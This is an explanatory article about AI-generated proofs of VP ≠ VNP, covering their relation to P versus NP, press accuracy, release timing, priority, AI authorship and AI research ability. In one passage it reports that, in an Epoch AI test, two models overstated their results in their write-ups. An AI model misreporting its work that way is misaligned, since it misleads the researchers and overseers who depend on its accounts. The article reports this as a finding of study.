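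The November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis changes little about Bürgisser's theorem, because the theorem's conclusion, VP ≠ VNP, has now been proved without any assumption about Boolean circuits. Bürgisser's method can still be useful for larger bounds, because the size of the Boolean circuits is polynomial in the size of the arithmetic ones. If counting the solutions of NP problems requires Boolean circuits of exponential size, the permanent requires arithmetic circuits far larger than the quasipolynomial bounds proved in November.

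The table shows how the statements are related.

| Statement | Status | Follows from VP ≠ VNP? | Follows if NP has no polynomial-size circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved | It is the same statement | Yes |
| #P has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth O((log n)²) | Open | Not known | Yes |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Not known | Yes |

### Relativization and algebrization

A method for resolving P versus NP must also get past barriers that rule out whole types of proof. Baker, Gill and Solovay found the relativization barrier in 1975. It rules out proofs that would work unchanged if every program could consult an oracle.

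One oracle makes P and NP equal by solving any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Both classes then contain exactly those problems. Another oracle separates them by hiding at most one secret string of each length and confirming it only when a program asks about that string. Checking a proposed string takes one question, but finding it may take exponentially many. At length 100, a program that asks 100⁵ = 10 billion questions covers a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings. A proof of P ≠ NP has to fail when programs can use the first oracle, so it must rely on some fact about the internal workings of real computations.

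In 1990 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan did this for a different question by showing how a powerful but untrusted computer can convince a much weaker one that a claimed value of the permanent is correct. The weaker computer asks about the permanent at randomly chosen values other than 0 and 1, where a false claim is hard to keep consistent. Similar arguments turn Boolean formulas into polynomials. That step requires seeing the formula, so these arguments do not relativize.

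Aaronson and Wigderson showed in 2008 that this is not enough for P versus NP either. They extended each oracle to a polynomial that programs can evaluate at values other than 0 and 1. Suppose an oracle answers 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial x + y − 2xy gives the same answers, but a program can also evaluate it at x = 3 and y = 5, where it equals −22. The arguments from 1990 still work with such oracles, but no argument that works with them can prove P ≠ NP. Aaronson and Wigderson called this barrier algebrization.

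The November proofs do not have to overcome either barrier in its original form, because VP ≠ VNP is not a statement about Boolean computation. A similar proof of P ≠ NP would have to overcome both. Diagonalization works in the presence of oracles, so the compression or some other step would have to use the details of Boolean circuits.

The known details of the arithmetic proofs do not suggest an obvious way to adapt them to Boolean circuits. Zhou's version of the rank argument relies on intermediate results of middling degree, and Boolean circuits have no equivalent of degree, because x AND x is x. The argument inspects how a circuit is built instead of only evaluating polynomials, which is a reason to think that algebrization need not stop such methods, but someone would still have to find a replacement for degree.

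Diagonalization has helped prove limits on Boolean circuits before. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved that polynomial-size circuits of a certain constant-depth type can't solve every problem in NEXP, an exponential-time version of NP. The proof combines diagonalization with a fast satisfiability algorithm that exploits the structure of these circuits. NEXP is much larger than NP, though, and constant-depth circuits are much weaker than general ones.

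### A Boolean lower bound from related work

OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper of November 24 comes closer to general Boolean circuits. It includes a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The bound applies to networks of tensors in which each tensor connects to three edges. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the size of these networks must grow faster than linearly with the input.

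Such networks can imitate Boolean circuits. An AND gate becomes an array whose entry at position (a, b, c) is 1 if c equals a AND b, and 0 otherwise. For given inputs, only one labelling of the wires with bits makes every entry 1, and its labels are the values the circuit would compute. The sum over all labellings therefore reproduces the circuit's result. State sums, the polynomials behind the VP ≠ VNP proofs, have the same form.

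OpenAI's Lean files cover the networks but not general Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself gives a Lean proof of the missing translation. That proof assumes OpenAI's hardness statement. The bound grows faster than linearly, at a rate that depends on a positive constant η, which has no explicit value yet.

This result is still far from settling P versus NP. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits requires a superpolynomial lower bound on circuit size for a problem in NP. Element distinctness has no such bound, because a program can solve it easily by sorting the list and comparing neighbors, and the audit includes polynomial-size circuits for it. But the result is evidence that tools from the algebraic results can also be used to study computation on bits.

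### Forecasts

Aaronson wrote on November 24 that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. When the physicist Daniel Harlow asked whether VP ≠ VNP had raised his confidence again, he gave an offhand answer of 96 percent. A small increase makes sense, because someone who believes P ≠ NP would usually have expected VP ≠ VNP too.

A day later, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Two more OpenAI results had appeared in the meantime. One proves that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is exactly 9/4, and the other gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for the number of linear gates that a Fourier transform needs. The lower bounds surprised him most, because he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He gave no date, and the day before he had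 written that nobody knew whether the proof would take a day or a year.

Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". On November 24 he wrote that the new result gives no technique for handling the full power of computation. On December 3 he added that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, even though nobody really understands why neural networks work as well as they do. He compared using language models on the problem to sending many cavemen to the moon.

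A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months or days. He pointed to Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, which mathematicians proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. VP ≠ VNP is an even closer example, because its proofs rule out every small arithmetic circuit. So the need to exclude infinitely many algorithms is not a good reason to think a proof that P ≠ NP is far off.

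The lack of a suitable method is a better reason. All three results that impressed Aaronson concern arithmetic or linear operations, and programs can do much more. The bound for element distinctness suggests that this limitation may not be permanent, but it is far too small to show that a proof of P ≠ NP is close. Aaronson's forecast relies more on how fast AI is producing lower bounds than on a known way to prove it.

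Gur wants further study of how far the new tools reach, but 张 reports that he also told *New Scientist* they are powerful for studying how hard computational problems are. Varun Kanade, at Oxford, told the magazine that P versus NP will still require new mathematical methods. Fortnow's view of the mathematics is similar, but Kanade did not predict how long finding those methods would take.

### How the press described the result

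Several reports got the relationship right. Antipov (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки*, described the problem as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic、OpenAI 各自宣称证明代数复杂度猜想 VP≠VNP*, wrote that the methods might inspire work on P versus NP but the result does not answer it. Naru News was the most thorough, with a section on the mistaken idea that P ≠ NP had also been proved.

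Others called the result a step toward P versus NP. 新智元 said that a half-century search was one step closer to its goal, and compared VP versus VNP to an outer wall that had fallen while the door inside stayed shut. The comparison is partly right, because by Bürgisser's theorem any proof of the circuit version of P ≠ NP would also prove VP ≠ VNP. But it also implies that a proof of P ≠ NP is now closer, and nobody knows whether these methods lead any further. Aaronson used similar language in *Every call* (2026), a satirical dialogue. "Step" is reasonable if it means progress on a related problem that experts wanted to solve first, but not if it means part of a known proof.

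In a Chinese report, 张 wrote that the work could provide new ideas for P versus NP and later quoted Kanade on the need for new methods. The financial newspaper 每日经济新闻 carried a short version of the report that kept the sentence about new ideas but left out Kanade's caveat.

Quanta Magazine correctly wrote that the implications for P versus NP remain open, but it also wrote that the proofs rule out computing the permanent in polynomial time. The proofs establish this only for arithmetic circuits. Proving it for ordinary programs would show that #P is strictly harder than polynomial time, which is still unproved. Faisal described VNP as the polynomials that one can verify efficiently, but VNP is defined in terms of exponentially large sums, and even checking a claimed value of the permanent is hard for machines that compute with exact real numbers.

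The blog post *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) correctly explains that the theorem covers only addition and multiplication. It also says that P could equal NP only if Boolean operations gave a faster way to compute permanents, but nobody has proved this implication. P = NP would make it easy to decide whether solutions exist, and even to estimate how many there are, but exact counting might still be hard.

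The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) confused the two problems most seriously. It said that Valiant posed P versus NP in 1979, but the problem he posed that year was VP versus VNP. P versus NP comes from a 1971 paper by Stephen Cook, and 新智元 traces the idea back to a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann.

In the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, Basu and Sabin (2026) distinguished VP versus VNP from P versus NP, calling it a "mathematical cousin." But most of the article is about what would happen to encryption if P equaled NP. Its summary warned that solving the problem would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk, though only a proof that P = NP could do that. Further down, Basu and Sabin explain that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP, and they quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who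 said that even a proof of P = NP would not necessarily break encryption in practice.

As Aaronson pointed out, encryption based on hard problems requires P ≠ NP, but even a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any particular code is secure. A problem can be hard in its worst cases and still be easy for the keys that people use.

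## How the proofs were found, released and credited

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing files, instead of submitting them to a journal. Each company keeps its mathematical papers there in a collection called a repository. GitHub saves every version, so the repositories are the best public evidence of when the proofs appeared.

### The timeline

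A change to a repository often starts on a branch, a separate copy that people can edit without affecting the main version. Merging the branch adds its contents to the main version. 新智元 gives both merge times in Beijing time:

| Merge into the main version | San Francisco | UTC | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1:43 p.m., November 23 | 9:43 p.m., November 23 | 5:43 a.m., November 24 |
| OpenAI | 5:30 p.m., November 23 | 1:30 a.m., November 24 | 9:30 a.m., November 24 |

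The merges were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, which 张 rounds to four hours.

The Dutch news site WATTBA reported a gap of more than five hours (*Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP*, 2026) but didn't explain what it had measured. People may have been able to read Anthropic's paper before it was merged into the main version, because Aaronson linked to a copy on a separate branch called vp-vnp. If Anthropic made that branch public at least 1 hour and 13 minutes before the merge, the two papers became readable at least five hours apart.

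Commit times alone don't show when the public could first see the files. A commit is a saved version of the files, and its date comes from the computer that created it, where the user can also set the date by hand. On November 23, Arielz (2026) linked to one of Anthropic's commits in *Arielz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This confirms the day from outside the company, but not the hour. The interval between the merges is the only clearly defined figure.

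### What the companies disclosed

According to Faisal, Anthropic said that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, while its researchers helped improve the presentation. This account leaves out how much the researchers guided the search. OpenAI attributed its proof to an unnamed internal model and did not say whether it was a GPT model.

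By November 25, neither company had said how long its model ran, according to 新智元. The prompts, computing power and number of failed attempts were also unknown to outsiders.

The prompts matter because they can contain mathematical ideas. A model told to combine Strassen's asymptotic spectrum with diagonalization already has a large part of the plan, while a model given only the conjecture has to find its own approach. Anthropic was more open about its prompting in August, when Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a staff member's challenge to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", which contains no hint about the method.

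Judging how reliably a model can do such work requires knowing how often it fails. OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how often its model failed on other problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. Of those results, 63 percent were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. For VP ≠ VNP, the public knows only that each company succeeded at least once, not how many attempts either model made.

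The cost of repeating such a result depends on run time and computing power. Leech and colleagues report that each October result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Anthropic disclosed that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These figures show that both companies can give such information, but they don't indicate what the November proofs cost.

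Even for the October results, OpenAI released the prompts for only ten proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at them. OpenAI called these summaries "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues objected to the name because the summaries were compressed.

Anthropic released the November proof of VP ≠ VNP before any human mathematician had checked it. In August, two mathematicians at Anthropic had validated Claude's paper before its release and written a short note explaining the proof to experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, who work on the same problem outside the company, had also examined the paper.

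On October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for that day's results and organize groups to study them. But scientists who publish data normally explain how they collected it, and by that standard the November release is incomplete.

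### Independence

In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, miho writes that the two companies developed their proofs independently, but gives no evidence for this. The public record suggests that neither proof was copied from the other, but that each company used the other's earlier work.

Claude could not have taken its proof from OpenAI's published paper, because Anthropic's came out first. OpenAI's model could have read Anthropic's paper only in the 3 hours and 47 minutes between the releases. Writing 440,000 lines of Lean in that time would require about 1,900 lines per minute, while Claude averaged about 820 on Fermat's Last Theorem. Many copies of a model working at once might be fast enough, but later parts of a proof depend on earlier ones, and checking the files in Lean takes time.

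OpenAI's theorem is also weaker than Anthropic's and does not cover characteristic 2. OpenAI would have had little reason to prove a weaker theorem if its model had had access to Claude's paper. OpenAI therefore very probably had its own proof before it could read Anthropic's.

The release times may still be connected. If OpenAI had planned to publish at a random moment in the next 30 days, it would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of publishing within 3 hours and 47 minutes of Anthropic. However, miho reports that OpenAI released nine more mathematical papers on November 24, so it may already have been about to publish. If it had planned to publish at a random moment in a two-day period, the chance would have been about 8 percent.

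According to Novaknown, the two companies had also published on the same day a month earlier, when both announced on October 26 that the exponential time hypothesis was false. This makes a coincidence less plausible. OpenAI may have brought its November release forward when it saw Anthropic's, or either company may have known about the other's plans. Either possibility could explain the timing without affecting how the models found their proofs.

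The bibliographies show a closer connection. Claude's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript. 新智元 does not name it, but OpenAI had several relevant manuscripts online by October 7. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists papers on the determinantal complexity of the permanent, on lower bounds for depth-three and depth-five circuits, and on matrix multiplication. WATTBA reports that OpenAI's paper, in turn, cites an October result by Claude for one of its methods.

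Mathematicians still call two discoveries independent when both rely on the same published papers. But these citations may help explain why two proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture appeared on the same day. Each company's October results were available to the other, and if those results contained an idea that both proofs needed, both models could have started using it at about the same time. This is only a possibility, because neither report says how important the cited works were to the proofs.

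Ideas can also pass between groups through the AI tools that mathematicians use. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong page that still receives new posts, describes such a concern from an earlier case. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had solved a version of the problem. He asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them.

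That case shows why outsiders cannot fully confirm from the papers alone that the proofs were independent, though it does not show that anything similar happened with VP ≠ VNP. To rule out this kind of transfer, outsiders would need to know what data each model was trained on and what it could read while working, and only the companies have those records.

### Priority

OpenAI wrote in its repository's changelog that its model obtained the result on November 6, which was 17 days before publication. 新智元 notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for the date. In its README, OpenAI left it to mathematicians to decide who was first.

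OpenAI could have proved the date of its manuscript without revealing the proof by publishing the file's cryptographic hash on November 6. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Anyone could now calculate the manuscript's hash and compare it with the published one. Robert Hooke used an older version of this method in 1676, when he published his law of springs as the scrambled letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force".

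Even if November 6 is correct, OpenAI's model might have finished the paper and the Lean version by that day, or it might have had only an argument that still needed repairs. Faisal's account of Anthropic's disclosure gives no discovery date, so Claude may have found its proof before or after November 6.

Mathematicians generally give more weight to the date of publication than to the date of discovery, because nobody can check or build on a proof that its discoverer keeps private. Anthropic published first, but mathematicians often share credit for independent work even when one person publishes much later. The Cook–Levin theorem, which founded the study of NP-completeness, is named after both Stephen Cook, who published it in 1971, and Leonid Levin, who published his version in 1973.

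By comparison, a gap of a few hours is negligible. Usual practice would be to credit both companies with proving VP ≠ VNP, and Anthropic alone with the stronger bound and the result in characteristic 2. The credit would be the same even if OpenAI could prove its earlier date.

新智元 points out that people now look first at merge times to decide who has priority. Journals traditionally use the date they received a paper. Merge times are more precise, but they show only when a company chose to publish.

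### Two bylines without a person

Neither paper's byline lists a person. Anthropic's is "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC", which resembles a researcher's name followed by an employer. OpenAI's names only the company that released the proof, not the model that produced it.

The main rules on AI authorship date from 2023, and all of them exclude AI models:

- arXiv, the site where mathematicians and computer scientists usually post new papers, said that authors should not list generative AI tools as authors. Each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced.
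- The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the leading conferences in computer science, also ruled out AI authors. It allows AI-generated material if the authors disclose it. Its authors must be identifiable people who made a substantial intellectual contribution and who take responsibility for the work.
- The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gave the reason that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. They also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

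Claude could not be an author under any of these rules. OpenAI's byline would also break the ACM's rule, because a company is not an identifiable person. arXiv has been more flexible about companies. OpenAI posted its GPT-4 technical report there in March 2023 with the company as the sole author, although a later version also lists individuals.

The companies avoided these restrictions by publishing in their own repositories. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its October release included procedures for revising and citing the papers, and the company was considering alternatives to GitHub that the mathematical community would host.

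Replacing Claude's name with a person's might not satisfy the rules. Anthropic says its researchers helped with the presentation, which may not count as the substantial intellectual contribution that the ACM requires. If it doesn't, nobody qualifies as an author, and the ACM could not publish the paper even if the proof is correct. The 2023 rules are designed for work in which a person did a substantial part and used AI as a tool. arXiv's condition would be easier to meet, because an Anthropic researcher could study the paper, take responsibility for it and disclose that Claude wrote it.

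### Answering for errors

The rules exclude AI models mainly because someone has to correct a paper when it is wrong, but a company can do that. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after posting them. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in its changelog, so readers can see what happened even though no individual's name was on the papers.

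Anthropic's arrangement for corrections is less clear. Faisal reports that the company does not maintain the repository containing Claude's paper and does not accept contributions to it. Anthropic could correct or withdraw the paper but has not promised to, and Claude cannot take on that duty because it has no control over what Anthropic publishes. The lack of a commitment to correct the paper is a better objection to Anthropic's byline than the lack of a human name, and the company could answer it by naming someone to handle corrections.

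Lean checks the logic, which makes this less urgent. WATTBA reports that the Lean checker ran on Anthropic's files without errors in an outside analysis, and that the files cover approximating circuits as well as exact ones. According to miho, three independently written checkers accepted the proof. A reader therefore does not have to rely on an author's reputation to believe the theorem.

But an author is responsible for more than the logic. Lean cannot check whether a paper credits the right people for an idea, describes earlier results fairly or explains its argument accurately in English. Errors of this kind are common reasons for corrections, and a paper with more than a hundred references has many places for them.

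### What a name is for

The best argument for naming Claude is that it did the work. If Anthropic's account is right, naming a researcher as the paper's author would credit that person with a discovery they did not make. Listing only the company would be less misleading, but would not show whether a person or a model found the proof.

Mathematicians have credited machines before. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has for decades listed his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, sometimes as the only author. However, Zeilberger chose the problems, wrote programs to solve them and could answer questions about the results. No person is known to have played that role for Claude's paper.

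Readers also learn less from a model's name than from a person's. "Claude" refers to many models, and Anthropic used an internal research version that it did not identify, so readers cannot tell which version wrote the paper or ask it to explain a step. A precise description of the model and its prompts would be more useful to them than a byline.

Universities also use credit to decide whom to hire and promote, and committees use it to award prizes. Claude cannot benefit in these ways, but Anthropic can benefit from Claude's credit because it sells access to models with the same name. The byline therefore also works as advertising. OpenAI's byline has the same effect because the company's name is its brand.

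Many journals already publish a statement of who designed, carried out and wrote up a study. Instead of fitting all this information in one line, a paper could use a similar statement to name the model, describe what people did and identify someone responsible for corrections. Anthropic's disclosure covers part of this, and OpenAI's covers less.

Later papers about these proofs may still have human authors. Someone who works through Claude's argument and explains it more clearly would qualify as the explanation's author under the 2023 rules, because they would be making an intellectual contribution and could take responsibility for what they wrote. They would still credit Claude with the original proof.

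## What the proofs show about AI doing research

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came near the end of eleven weeks in which AI models settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Wright reported in *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (2026). On October 6 the company released solutions to 372 more problems, including the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, her husband, Aaronson, wrote in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026).

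On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed on November 23, and a day later OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4.

The effort per problem fell quickly. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. By October, Aaronson writes, a single general-purpose model took about three hours for each problem it solved.

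### A lower bound against every circuit

Many of October's best-known results in computer science were faster algorithms. The lower bounds that Aaronson (2026) highlighted in *The Mathocalypse* applied to restricted kinds of computation, such as a shallow type of quantum circuit. His only lower bound for the permanent was the cubic bound on determinantal complexity, whereas VP ≠ VNP rules out small arithmetic circuits of every shape. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", although the same year had already brought the unique games proof and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

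Gasarch's posts on matrix multiplication show how little experts expected such bounds. Between 1990 and August 2026, people and programs lowered the best known exponent only from about 2.376 to 2.371. OpenAI's October algorithm lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch thought 2.25 was simple enough to be the final answer. He planned to believe it was if nobody improved on it within a few weeks, and it had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

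OpenAI's proof shows that any arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions, no matter how many additions and subtractions it uses. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million. Gasarch compared his earlier attitude to the long history of trying to trisect an angle with ruler and compass. For centuries, people believed the task was impossible before they had any idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

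In this case the model also had to find out which answer was true. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Most experts had also guessed wrong about unitary synthesis, a question about building quantum operations. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed it in 2007, and OpenAI's model answered it in October.

Claude's proof combines the asymptotic spectrum, which Strassen developed by 1991, with rank arguments and diagonalization, which are older. This gives some support to critics who say that AI only combines known ideas, but complexity theorists had all three for 35 years without finding a combination that worked.

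One of the October results is harder to explain as recombination. It concerns the number of colors needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The best lower bound had been five, from a graph of 1,581 points that cannot be colored with four. OpenAI's model raised the bound to six by proving that any valid coloring with five colors would lead to one with a weak form of measurability, a technical kind of regularity, and that no such coloring exists. Gasarch had assumed that the improvement came from a bigger graph. Mathematicians had studied measurable colorings before, but he considers it new to use them to prove something about all colorings.

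Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not test this claim, because it did not need such techniques.

### Who did which part

By Anthropic's account, as Faisal reports, Claude took its proof of VP ≠ VNP all the way from discovery to formalization. Other results of the autumn left more of the work to people:

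| Result | Made public | Main ideas | Explanation for human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths | October 5 | Anthropic model | Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, October 5 |
| Unique games conjecture | October 6 | OpenAI model | Moshkovitz's talks, late October |
| Exponential time hypothesis refuted | October 26 | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, by October 28 |
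| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | Claude model in a startup's research system | Guy Blanc and colleagues, by November 8 |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | November 23 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues, November 23 |
| VP ≠ VNP | November 23 | Claude and an OpenAI model | Outlines by Fortnow and Aaronson, November 24 |

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers on a list add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps, and many researchers believed that no smaller exponent was possible. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for reducing the exponent to 1.9992. Ignoring constants, this saves less than 2 percent of the steps for a billion numbers, but the result refutes the belief. Anthropic paid Alman and Williams to write the paper, so experts had already digested the work before it was made public.

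The spanning tree problem is to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes the paper as crediting the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song checked the argument and then simplified it.

For VP ≠ VNP, nobody did this work before the release. The two outlines of November 24 describe only the overall strategy.

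### How often the models succeed

Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. It fully solved about 6 percent.

This rate is very high for open problems, many of which mathematicians had worked on for years, though it is low for a tool. According to Aaronson, the model made only one attempt on each problem, so we can infer little from the rate about what longer runs or repeated attempts could achieve.

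Proofs soon appeared of three conjectures missing from OpenAI's October 6 release. One was the conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up answering certain yes-or-no questions on random inputs. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried it and wondered why it was so much harder than the others. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence then proved it with an internal Claude model, and had told Aaronson several weeks before the announcement. The other two were the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, and proofs of both appeared within seven weeks of the release.

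Outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more computing or more attempts. The October release also had no proof of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson was sure that this was not "for lack of trying".

### Research that a computer cannot check

Mathematics suits this kind of automation unusually well because a model can produce many wrong proofs, as long as Lean rejects them and accepts a correct one. In most research, a wrong answer is much harder to detect. For example, a new way of training AI models has to be tested in expensive experiments, and somebody has to decide what the results mean.

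In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on a task of this kind. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

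In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These tests were small, covering one training method and two questions, and they did not use the unreleased models behind the November proofs. They do not show that those models would fail at experimental research, but they are a good reason not to infer success there from success in mathematics. The overstated write-ups are especially relevant, because Lean would have rejected a theorem stronger than its proof.

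Similar mistakes turn up in the parts of mathematical papers that Lean does not check. One of OpenAI's October papers improves a lower bound on van der Waerden numbers. The number W(k, r) is the smallest W such that, however one colors the whole numbers from 1 to W with r colors, some k equally spaced numbers have the same color. Lean verified the new bound, but Gasarch noticed that the paper misquotes the old one as a constant times rᵏ, when it was a constant times rᵏ⁻¹. He wondered what else the paper had got wrong, though he still assumed the proof was correct.

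The November proofs also do not show how well AI can choose research questions. Valiant had stated the conjecture precisely in 1979 and identified the permanent as the polynomial to study, and other researchers had spent decades explaining why an answer would matter. Much research, in mathematics and other fields, consists of finding a precise question and working out why it matters.

### From a proof to an understanding

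The unique games conjecture is the best-documented case of people learning to understand an AI proof. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 1, in which only remainders after division by a prime p count. Take p = 5 and the equations

x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 3, x₁ − x₃ = 4

Setting x₁ = 0 gives x₂ = 4 from the first equation and x₃ = 1 from the second, and these values also satisfy the third. Following the equations from variable to variable in this way finds a solution whenever one exists.

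A few wrong equations make this method unreliable. If a random 1 percent of the equations are wrong, a chain of 100 contains at least one error about 63 percent of the time. The conjecture, now a theorem, is that for large enough p, even when some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1 percent.

OpenAI published its proof with a Lean version. Moshkovitz started reading the paper the same night and described it in messages that Aaronson posted. She found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known impossibility results. To learn what one component of the proof guaranteed, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The central construction seemed alien to her, and she suspected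 a more natural proof existed.

Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time on the proof for about three weeks, working with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, while still using GPT-6 Astra. She gave two talks on the proof in Berkeley at the end of October and scheduled another in Austin for November 4. In her abstract, which Aaronson reproduces, she identifies the main innovation as a new error-correcting code, "Hadamard with a noise test".

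The ordinary Hadamard code turns a short message into a long table. For the message 1, 0, 1, the table has eight entries, one for each subset of the three bits, and each entry is the sum of the selected bits modulo 2. Two different messages always give tables that differ in half their entries, so inconsistent answers can be caught by reading only a few entries. This makes such codes useful in hardness proofs. Moshkovitz also picked out two ingredients that might be useful elsewhere: a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one, and a way to bound a probability using harmonic numbers.

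The Lean version had established from the first day that the theorem was true, but it did not show which parts of the proof were new or worth reusing. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls learning the same distinction as a graduate student in 1985. He spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. But when his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none to give. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

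The papers on VP ≠ VNP are short enough for people to read, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean without a written paper, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it takes up more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. Someone will have to find a much shorter argument before number theorists can learn from it the way Moshkovitz learned from the unique games proof.

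AI can also help make proofs easier to read. Fortnow thinks Claude writes proofs up better than OpenAI's October model did, and he had it produce a clearer version of the unique games paper. Gasarch asked why OpenAI had not done that itself. Fortnow defends the October papers a little, because people write confusing proofs too. Noam Nisan once told him that readers understand a badly written proof better because they have to work out the details themselves, but Fortnow does not accept this as an excuse for bad writing.

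### Objections to how the companies publish

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thought this position was untenable because open problems are there for anyone to solve, even a company that people hate, and because no one could enforce a ban once these abilities spread to ordinary subscribers. He still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

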